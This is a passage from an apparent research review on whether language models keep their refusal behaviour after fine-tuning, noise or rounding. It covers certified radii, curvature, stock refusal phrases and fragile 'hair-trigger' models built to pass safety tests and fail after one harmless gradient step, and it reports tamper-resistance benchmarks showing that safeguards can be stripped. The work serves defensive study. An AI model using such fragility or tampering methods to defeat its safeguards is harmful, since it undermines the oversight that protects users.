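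Guo and colleagues also measured the sharpness of safety, the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix computed from refusal answers. Safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for a similar measure on science questions. They conclude that this sharpening disrupts refusal.

The sharpening could instead be a result of the model refusing less often. With two possible tokens, the slope of the refusal's log-probability with respect to the margin is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. The square of this slope is 0.000001 at p = 0.999 and 0.49 at p = 0.3, so the measured sharpness would rise whenever a model stopped refusing, for any reason.

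Training examples whose gradients conflict with safety make the loss of safety behaviour worse, but removing that conflict does not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict by one measure, and attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. This weakens a competing explanation to the routing account, in which a few unusual examples do the damage because their gradients conflict with safety.

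If late layers control refusal, the total length of an update is a poor measure of its effect on refusal, because it counts a change in a middle layer the same as an equal change in the last one. In that case, it would be better to limit the change to each layer separately, or to each weight, as an interval box does. Guo and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, so their results don't show whether much larger models behave the same way.

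### Refusals as memorised phrases

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute the loss of safety behaviour under fine-tuning to the stock phrases models learn to use when refusing. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its answers to safe instructions accounted for about 1%. They argue that a stock refusal is an outlier, with little connection to the request or to the model's usual way of writing, which makes it easy to learn and overwrite.

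In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a natural reply to the specific request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The gradients at the final matrix had norms of 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, but only 7.3 for the natural replies. The researchers acknowledge that these measurements cannot separate the effects of a reply's length, its relevance to the prompt and its ordinary wording.

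The evidence is mixed on whether models forget safety training more slowly when it uses natural replies instead of hard refusals. After safety training, Mistral-7B answered 23.9% of AdvBench prompts harmfully if it had learned hard refusals and 10.5% if it had learned natural replies. Further fine-tuning raised these rates to 86.5% and 70.1%, an increase of about 60 points each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose by 26 points with hard refusals and 30 with natural replies. Both models ended up safer with natural replies, but mainly because they had started out safer. In a third comparison, which used the BeaverTails safety data, natural replies did slow the loss, with an increase of 26 points compared with 38 for hard refusals.

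A certified radius for refusal must be smaller than the distance between the model's current weights and its weights before it learned to refuse. If a very short update can make a model memorise a stock phrase, unsafe weights must lie just as close. Zhang and colleagues did not report the lengths of these updates, so it is still unknown whether natural replies require longer ones.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

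Several of these explanations suggest that a developer could protect safety by finding the directions it depends on and preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. For each weight matrix, they found the main directions in which safety or alignment training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions.

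Harmful updates did not have a larger share of their squared length in these directions than useful updates. But movement in these directions had more effect than movement in random ones, and it strengthened whatever the update was teaching, so maths updates improved maths more and harmful updates did more harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions matter for learning in general and are not specific to safety.

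Next they trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered maths ability less. When they compared the main directions of useful, harmful and safety updates in pairs, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

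These experiments rule out only the linear subspaces they tested, which come from the weight changes in earlier training. The sensitive directions in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* come from the Fisher matrix, so they may be different. Refusals could still depend on a small number of directions that useful learning also needs. If so, ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights along those directions from its first step, and curvature would not be needed to explain the damage. A guarantee that limited movement only in those directions could allow much longer updates than one that limited the total length of the update, but it would also restrict what the model could learn.

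## Models that behave identically but differ in how easily they change

Most of the guarantees so far limit the length of an update, but the length needed to break a network depends on which weights it uses to compute its function. For example, a hidden ReLU unit with an input of 1, a positive incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂ produces the output w₁ × w₂. Multiplying w₁ by 100 and dividing w₂ by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 100 multiplies its output by 100. Similarly, multiplying a hidden layer's weights and biases by any positive number c and dividing the next layer's weights by c doesn't change the network's output.

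Suppose the output must stay positive, as a refusal margin must. With weights (1, 1), the smallest update that causes a failure sets one weight to zero and has length 1. With weights (100, 0.01), lowering the second weight by 0.01 is enough. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to each weight causes a failure in fewer than one in 10²² draws at (1, 1), but in 46% of draws at (100, 0.01).

The effects of a training step differ just as much, because the slope of the output with respect to each weight equals the other weight. A gradient step of size 0.01 that lowers the output moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.99), which reduces the output from 1 to about 0.98. With the same step size, the weights (100, 0.01) move to about (100, −0.99), which reduces the output from 1 to about −99.

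### Flat minima and stored weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to criticise the popular explanation that trained networks work on new data because training finds flat minima, settings of the weights around which the loss hardly rises. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that almost any minimum has an equivalent with arbitrarily large curvature. They also proved that the region of nearly constant loss around such a minimum has infinite volume, because it follows the endless curve of equivalent weights. All the equivalents perform identically on new data, so neither curvature nor volume alone can explain that performance. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) later found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on synthetic tasks.

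The criticism doesn't apply to weight changes. Performance on new data depends only on the function the network computes, but rounding, noise and gradient descent act on the weights themselves. The network at (100, 0.01) is fragile, so a measure that rates it as fragile is correct.

The width of a safety basin therefore describes one particular set of stored weights. Chen and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, so making the layers very unequal in this way would narrow the basin they measure. Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer's norm, so rescaling whole layers would not affect their result.

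### Measuring updates in a way that rescaling does not affect

One option is to measure each layer's change relative to that layer's norm, as in the bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. Breaking either version of the example then takes a 100% change in one weight. However, an error of the same absolute size can be a much larger relative change in one version than in the other. An error of 0.01 in each weight is a 1% change at (1, 1), but a 100% change in the second weight at (100, 0.01).

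Relative change per layer still depends on the scaling of individual units. In a layer with two hidden units, each with an incoming weight of 1, erasing the second unit's incoming weight changes the layer by 71% of its norm. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the outputs the same, but erasing the second unit's incoming weight then changes the layer by only 1% of its norm.

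*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that neither kind of rescaling affects. The bound uses the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. If no weight changes sign, the total change in the outputs is at most the sum of the absolute changes in these products, multiplied by the largest absolute input value or 1, whichever is greater. The example has a single path with a product of 1 in both versions, so the bound certifies every update that keeps both weights positive and their product below 2.

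For pruning, or for rounding towards zero, two runs of the network are enough to compute the sum. Gonon and colleagues also used the path products to decide which weights to prune from a ResNet-18. After retraining, the network was as accurate as one pruned by the usual method, which removes the smallest weights. When they randomly rescaled the network first, the usual method removed different weights and accuracy fell sharply, while their method removed the same ones. The theorem does not cover attention, so it cannot yet certify a language model.

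The Fisher matrix F measures how quickly a network's output probabilities change as its weights change, and its use isn't limited to ReLU networks. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness measured with F is the same for all equivalent versions of a network. But F describes only the effect of very small updates, so a certificate would also have to bound how much F changes at nearby weights.

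Interval certificates need no special norm. If a box lets both weights in the example range from 0.5 to 1.5, the corresponding box for the rescaled network lets one weight range from 50 to 150 and the other from 0.005 to 0.015. The same proof covers both boxes, and this is also true of the boxes used for locally invariant domains.

### A limit on what tests of outputs can prove

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) calls a model aligned if it produces none of the prompt–answer pairs on a forbidden list. A model has a stronger property if it still produces none of them after one gradient step on a given dataset, whatever the step size. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, no test that only looks at a model's answers can establish the stronger property, even with unlimited queries. This holds even if the dataset is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

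The proof uses a network that ends by multiplying a vector x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A leaves every output unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel, but it changes the gradients. Before the replacement, a gradient step of size η on W₂ changes the output for a forbidden prompt by −η(a · b), where b is the prompt's hidden vector W₁x and a is the sum of the training examples' hidden vectors, each multiplied by the model's error on that example. After the replacement, a step of the same size changes the output by −η(A⁻¹a · A⁻¹b).

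For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), so that a · b = 0.6. Choose A⁻¹ to stretch the hidden space tenfold along the direction (1, −2). The components of a and b along this direction have opposite signs, so the dot product becomes −19.2. A step on W₂ that used to lower the output for the forbidden prompt now raises it by 32 times that amount. The step also changes W₁, but the stretching cannot enlarge that effect. Bakman and colleagues show that a suitable A can make the output after the step equal any chosen number. They also prove that a single step can produce many forbidden answers at once, up to roughly the number of hidden units.

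The proof covers a narrow setting in which the output is a single number, the loss is the squared error, and only the last two matrices change. The choice of A also depends on the training data and the step size, so the proof does not produce one model that fails after every possible update. However, transformers contain similar pairs of matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes two places in each standard attention head where an invertible matrix and its inverse cancel.

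### Language models that fail after one harmless step

To test the idea, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two chat models. They then took one gradient step on 32 harmless examples. The table gives safety scores on AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The fragile versions were designed around the examples in the third column.

| Model | Before the step | Original Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | School maths |
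|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Fragile Mistral-7B | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral scored higher than the original, so a buyer comparing test results would have chosen it. After the step, other fragile versions began to give false answers or reveal information they had seemingly lost. One version of Llama answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6.2% after it.

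Further harmless training did not repair the damage. After 200 steps on the original examples, the fragile Llama's score was still only 0.185. The method did not produce safe models that would fail after a step one-tenth as large. The models from that attempt were already unsafe before the step, and the step hardly changed them.

Unlike the pairs in the theorem, these models do not behave identically to the originals. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently thorough tests might distinguish them from the originals, but reply that a builder can prepare a model to pass any fixed benchmark.

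### What access to the weights adds

The theorem rules out any argument that a model will stay safe after fine-tuning because it passed enough tests beforehand. It does not rule out proofs computed from the weights, because two models with identical outputs can have different weights. In the two-weight example, bounding the slope and applying the margin-Lipschitz argument gives a certified radius of 0.52 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (100, 0.01).

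If one gradient step of length r breaks a model, no valid certificate for that model can have a radius greater than r, so a very fragile model can receive only a tiny radius. Ordinary language models also receive tiny radii, because the available bounds are so loose. A tiny radius is therefore not evidence of sabotage, and current certificates would probably fail to distinguish a fragile language model from an ordinary one.

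Randomized smoothing also remains valid, because its bound holds for any function of the weights. If adding noise to the weights breaks the fragile model, the noise test will detect the failures. If the fragile model still behaves safely under noise, the smoothed model will stay safe after short updates, though the model without noise may not. The noise test uses only the model's answers, but adding the noise requires access to the weights, so the theorem does not rule out the test.

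A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model and test the result. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly would have exposed both fragile models, but a single step on maths problems would have missed most of the danger. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update.

### Whether ordinary training produces such models

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training commonly produces models this fragile. They leave open how often milder fragility occurs, such as in a model that fails only after many harmless steps.

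Theory gives some reasons to expect training to avoid extreme imbalances. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient is always perpendicular to the curve of equivalent weights. In the two-weight example, the gradient points along (w₂, w₁) and the curve runs along (w₁, −w₂), so their dot product is zero. In a small attention model, the gradient's measured component along such directions was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is within rounding error.

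Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that when a network is trained with infinitely small steps, the sum of each ReLU unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights never changes. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, this difference is 0 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), so training that starts from small weights cannot reach the second point.

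Real training takes larger steps on random batches of data, which can move the weights along the curve. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this randomness pulls the weights towards a single equilibrium on each curve, wherever they start. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces the imbalance. The theory also covers pairs of matrices like those in the hair-trigger proof, but the equilibrium depends on the noise in the gradients, so the weights themselves can remain unequal. These results do not apply directly to most language models, because developers usually train them with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately.

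Ordinary training left at least one widely used network, the small image classifier MobileNetV2, badly unbalanced. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) report that rounding its weights and internal signals to 8 bits lowered its accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%. In one early layer, some groups of weights covered a much wider range than others, so a rounding grid wide enough for the large weights was too coarse for the small ones.

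Nagel and colleagues first replaced the network's activation function with ordinary ReLU. The resulting network was 71.70% accurate before 8-bit rounding and 0.11% accurate after it. They then rescaled neighbouring layers to even out the ranges, without changing the network's function. After the same rounding, the rescaled network was 69.91% accurate. Simple 8-bit rounding lowered ResNet18's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the problem is not universal.

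There is also evidence that language models can become more fragile while their test results improve. Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models, with up to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. Models trained on more text predicted text better, but the same amount of noise added to their weights damaged them more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. These experiments did not measure safety, but Guo and colleagues found a comparable difference between their two versions of Llama with extra refusal training. Both refused every test request at first, but the same harmless fine-tuning damaged one more than the other.

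## Training and fine-tuning so that the guarantees apply

The certified radii for language models are far smaller than the updates people make. A developer can try to close this gap by training the model to be less sensitive to weight changes, or by keeping every later update inside the certified region.

### Training with noise in the weights

The most direct way to make a model tolerate weight noise is to add the noise during training. Chen and colleagues call their version the GO (Gaussian-augmented) optimizer. It minimises the average loss of noisy copies of the model,

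E[ −log p(x | θ + ε) ],

where x is a training text and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. At each step, the software draws fresh noise, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the weights without noise. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary step.

A GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, pre-trained for 300,000 steps with noise of σ = 0.01, had a loss of 2.97 on the kind of text used in pre-training, slightly worse than the 2.94 of a model trained without noise. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the loss on that text rose to 3.37 in the noise-trained model and 3.49 in the ordinary one. Both models learned the Alpaca data at nearly the same rate.

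### Training against the worst nearby weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) prepares the model for a damaging update instead of a random one. It minimises

max L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is the training loss. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. It needs two gradient computations per step, which doubles the cost of training.

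Chen and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training and with continuous dropout, which multiplies a network's activations by random noise during training. They trained each GPT-2 model for 40,000 steps and then changed its weights. The table gives the loss on the original kind of text.

| Training method | No change | Random noise, length 225 | Fine-tuning on C4, length 1.1 | Fine-tuning on C4, length 3.9 |
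|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.05 | 3.68 | 4.90 | 8.53 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 8.26 |
| Continuous dropout, σ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 6.73 | 10.42 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 6.69 |

They conclude that a model which withstands noise better will also lose less in fine-tuning, but their own results don't always support this. Continuous dropout made the model more tolerant of noise than ordinary training did, but fine-tuning damaged it more. GO did best under noise and after the longer C4 update, while SAM did best after the shorter one. On Alpaca, GO outperformed ordinary training only for updates longer than about 2.3.

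Neither GO nor SAM produces a certificate. SAM searches for one bad update, so the loss it finds is a lower limit on the worst case, and a certificate needs an upper limit. GO comes closer, because the smoothing bound starts from a model's average score under noise. The developer would still have to measure that score after training and run the model with fresh noise. If a GO-trained model scored 0.9 at σ = 0.01, its certified radius would be 0.013, and the shorter C4 update in the table is almost 90 times that length. The experiments also did not test refusals, because the GPT-2 models had no safety training.

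### Protecting the neurons most closely tied to safety

SAM protects all the weights equally, which may restrict some that have nothing to do with safety. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, apply it to only 1% of a model's neurons. They train a linear classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the model's internal state at its last layer, then select the neurons whose output vectors align most closely with the classifier's direction. Safety training minimises the worst preference loss that a small change to those neurons can cause. This loss is low when the model favours the safer of two answers.

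This selection had little effect when nothing else changed. Llama-3-8B, trained with a standard preference loss called DPO, had an average attack success rate of 28.8% without protection, 26.8% when SAM covered all neurons and 26.3% when it covered only the selected ones. These averages come from one judge and four safety benchmarks that differed from the training data. On test prompts like the training data, selective protection did slightly worse than none. The paper's main comparison shows a much larger drop, from 26.6% with DPO to 2.8% with the full method. But Dr.DPO, a preference loss designed for unreliable training labels, already reached 4.4% without protection against weight changes.

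Yang, Tao and colleagues also estimate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe:

δ ≈ √( 2(τ − L) / λ ),

where L is the current loss, τ is the highest acceptable loss and λ is the largest curvature of the loss among the selected neurons. Their method reduced λ to 6.2, compared with 9.5 for Dr.DPO, which would lengthen δ by about 23% at the same loss. This is not a certified radius. The formula ignores the slope of the loss, assumes that the curvature stays the same as the weights move, and covers changes to the selected neurons only. The experiments tested unfamiliar prompts and mislabelled training data, not models whose weights had changed after training.

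### Refining a safety-trained model without gradients

Liu and colleagues add a short refinement stage after ordinary safety training. They pick a random direction v and measure the loss f at two points, θ + βv and θ − βv, where β is a small number. They then move the weights along v in proportion to

−( f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ) / (2β).

If the loss is higher on the + side, the weights move towards the − side. Averaged over many random directions, these steps follow the slope of the loss under weight noise, so the objective resembles GO's. This is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses values of the loss and not its gradient. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the refinement took 152 seconds, after 1,147 seconds of ordinary safety training, and used about a third as much memory.

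Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. With weights rounded to 4 bits, Llama Guard 3 classified 18.3% of attacks as successful on the original model, 8.3% after 100 ordinary training steps and 7.3% after refinement. Refinement helped more when the model's internal signals were also rounded to 4 bits, where the rates were 37.0%, 25.0% and 17.7%. At the highest level of weight noise, two measures of attack success fell by about one point after refinement and another rose by about one point.

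These figures come from a version that refines only the layers in which noise or rounding raises the safety loss most. Refining every layer worked better for a model with 4-bit weights, with an attack success rate of 5.7% instead of 7.3%. The method of choosing layers therefore needs more evidence.

The main theorem shows that if a model's ordinary loss has zero slope at its current weights, one small enough refinement step is expected to reduce the gap between the average loss under noise and the loss without noise. The theorem does not bound the damage from any particular update, so it provides no certificate. The experiments covered noise and rounding but not fine-tuning.

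### Keeping the update within a limit

A limit on the length of an update is easy to enforce. After each training step, the software measures the update's length, which is the distance between the original and current weights. If the length exceeds the limit r, the software scales the whole update down to length r. Any certificate that covers all updates up to length r then applies, whatever data the training used. Projection into a certified box is similar but limits each weight separately.

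For Qwen2.5-7B, such a limit would allow only very small weight changes during training, because the longer of the two Alpaca updates was about 800 times the certified radius. Training under the limit from the start could move the weights in a more useful direction, but still only within that radius.

Low-rank adapters limit the rank of an update but not its length. This is not enough for a certificate, because multiplying an adapter by a thousand leaves its rank unchanged. The shortest update to a single layer that breaks a decision can itself have rank one. Limiting the number of changed weights is also not enough, because in the network with weights (100, 0.01), changing one weight by 0.01 caused a failure. Limits on rank or sparsity can therefore support the certificates described so far only when combined with a limit on length.

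### Constraining weights and activations together

Fine-tuning can also avoid the directions that matter for harmful prompts and move freely in the others. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, do this by collecting the vectors that enter a layer when the model correctly refuses harmful prompts. If X is the matrix of these vectors, an update ΔW leaves the layer's outputs on them unchanged when

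ΔW X = 0.

They find the directions in which X has almost no variance and project each step of training onto those directions.

For example, suppose the harmful prompts always produce the vector (1, 0) and training would add (0.3, 0.5) to one row of the matrix. The projection reduces this update to (0, 0.5), which doesn't change the output for (1, 0). But if changes elsewhere in the network turn that vector into (1, 0.2), the projected update shifts the output by 0.1.

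The method therefore also penalises changes in activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, to identify features associated with refusal. During fine-tuning, it runs some harmful prompts through the model and adds a penalty to the loss for any shift in those features.

For a fixed prompt, the activations in a layer change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so a tight enough limit on all the weights would also limit the activations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues argue that limiting either weights or activations alone can never be sufficient, which is too strong a claim in this case. Their penalty on activations helps because their projection covers only some of the weight matrices.

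When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on three ordinary tasks with the combination, it gave unsafe answers to an average of 10.8% of malicious prompts, compared with 52.5% after unconstrained fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new tasks was 85% in both cases. When half of the training data for one task was harmful, the shares of unsafe answers were 30.8% and 82.0%. A higher learning rate weakened the protection, and the share of unsafe answers reached 68%. The constraints hold only approximately and only for prompts like those in X, so they do not amount to a certificate.

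### How much a model can learn within a guarantee

Chen and colleagues suggest that future models could learn new skills without leaving the guaranteed region. A network's capacity grows with the number of its weights and with how far they may move, so a larger model with a wider basin should have more room to learn.

For a smoothed model, however, the guarantee limits learning. The smoothing bound applies to every score between 0 and 1, including accuracy on the new task, so an update of length r can change z = Φ⁻¹(score) by at most r/σ. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% changes z by 2.56, which requires an update of length at least 2.56σ. To guarantee a safety score of 0.9 after an update of that length, the smoothed model must start with a score of 0.99994, or about six failures in 100,000. These figures do not depend on the model's size.

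A noise test can establish a failure rate that low, so the theory allows substantial learning, but finding a short enough update is difficult. For Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.001, where its measured safety score was almost perfect, 2.56σ is 0.0026, about a hundredth of the length of the shorter Alpaca update. Chen and colleagues did not test whether training could teach a new skill within such a distance.

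A certified box has no such built-in limit, because it can give wide ranges to weights that matter for the new task but not for the old one. In the experiments with handwritten digits, this worked well only when the developer had a sample of the new task in advance.

### Proving the size of a private update

A limit on an update is of little use to customers or regulators if they can't check it, but a company that fine-tunes a model for others may want to keep the weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes a way to prove that an update respects agreed limits without revealing the weights. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to each version of the model, which is a short code that binds the company to those weights without disclosing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a customer or regulator verify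 that the update is within the limits and reveals nothing else.

The method works on one block of weights at a time and can prove three kinds of limit:

- For length, the software multiplies every entry of the update by a random sign and adds up the results. The sum is typically about as large as the update's length. The company proves that many such sums all fall below a threshold.
- For rank, it encodes the weight matrix as a polynomial in two variables. An update of rank r is then a sum of r products, each of a polynomial in one variable and a polynomial in the other. Checking this equation at one random point exposes a false claim with very high probability.
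- For sparsity, the company commits to a short list of changes. A random weighted sum of the declared changes has to match the same weighted sum of the real ones.

For a model with seven billion weights, the complete proof takes up 3.8 megabytes. Producing it took 8.2 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and checking it took about 0.3 seconds.

The check on length is weaker than Shang and Chen report. Their formulas do not support their claim that it almost always rejects an update more than 10% over the limit. If the limit is 0.05, the error probability is one in 2³⁰, and the unstated constant in their formula is 1, the check uses about 8,300 random sums and a threshold of 7.8 times the limit. An update 10% over the limit, spread over many weights, would then fail the check about once in a hundred million attempts. An update to a single weight could be more than seven times the limit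 and pass every time, because random signs do not change the size of a single number. Limiting the average of the squared sums would reliably detect a 10% excess, but it would require a different proof.

Shang and Chen acknowledge that even a perfect check would prove only that the update is small. They recommend a limit of two to three times the length of legitimate updates, and expect changes that remove safety behaviour to be larger, higher in rank or less sparse. In the Qwen2.5-7B measurements, however, fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples moved the weights less than either Alpaca run did, so a length limit that allowed the Alpaca updates would also allow the harmful one.

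A proof that bounds the length of an update would be more useful if combined with a safety certificate. If a certificate covers every update up to length r, a sound proof that the update is shorter than r extends the guarantee to a model whose weights remain secret. The limit on update length would then come from the certificate instead of from the length of typical updates.

### When someone tries to remove the safety behaviour

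Anyone who downloads a model's weights can ignore all these limits. Some developers therefore try to train models whose refusals survive deliberate attempts to remove them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous tests. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, examined how to test such claims.

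Independent tests have generally been less favourable than developers' own. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. *TamperBench* itself covers 21 models with up to eight billion weights and nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. For each model and kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a knowledge test. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how specific and convincing an answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

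The 21 models included five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or misuse. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was 0.18 before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the original model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some defences helped against milder changes. In one test with at most 64 steps of fine-tuning and only 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness ended at 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence in this comparison. Such training may therefore protect against accidents even when it fails against a determined person.

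A certificate for small updates would not stop that person either, because someone who controls the weights can move them further than any certified radius. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pre-training data, so that the safeguard does not depend on refusals alone. The TamperBench experiments did not cover such filtering.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Certified updates are better suited to developers who want to stay within agreed limits and need to show that they have. Makers of medical devices are already in this position. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of a device that uses AI to submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new marketing submission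 for each one.

Such a plan could include a certified region of weights. Suppose a device reads medical scans with a fixed network followed by one linear layer, and the maker wants to adapt that layer to each hospital. The maker could certify a box of weights in which the error rate on the original patient population stays below 10%, and promise in the plan to keep every update inside it. The interval bounds would be exact for each scan because only the linear layer changes.

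The certificate would replace only some of the testing. It would show that the device still works for patients like those in the original test set, but hospitals usually need an update because their patients or scanners are different. The maker would still have to test each updated device on scans from the hospital that will use it.
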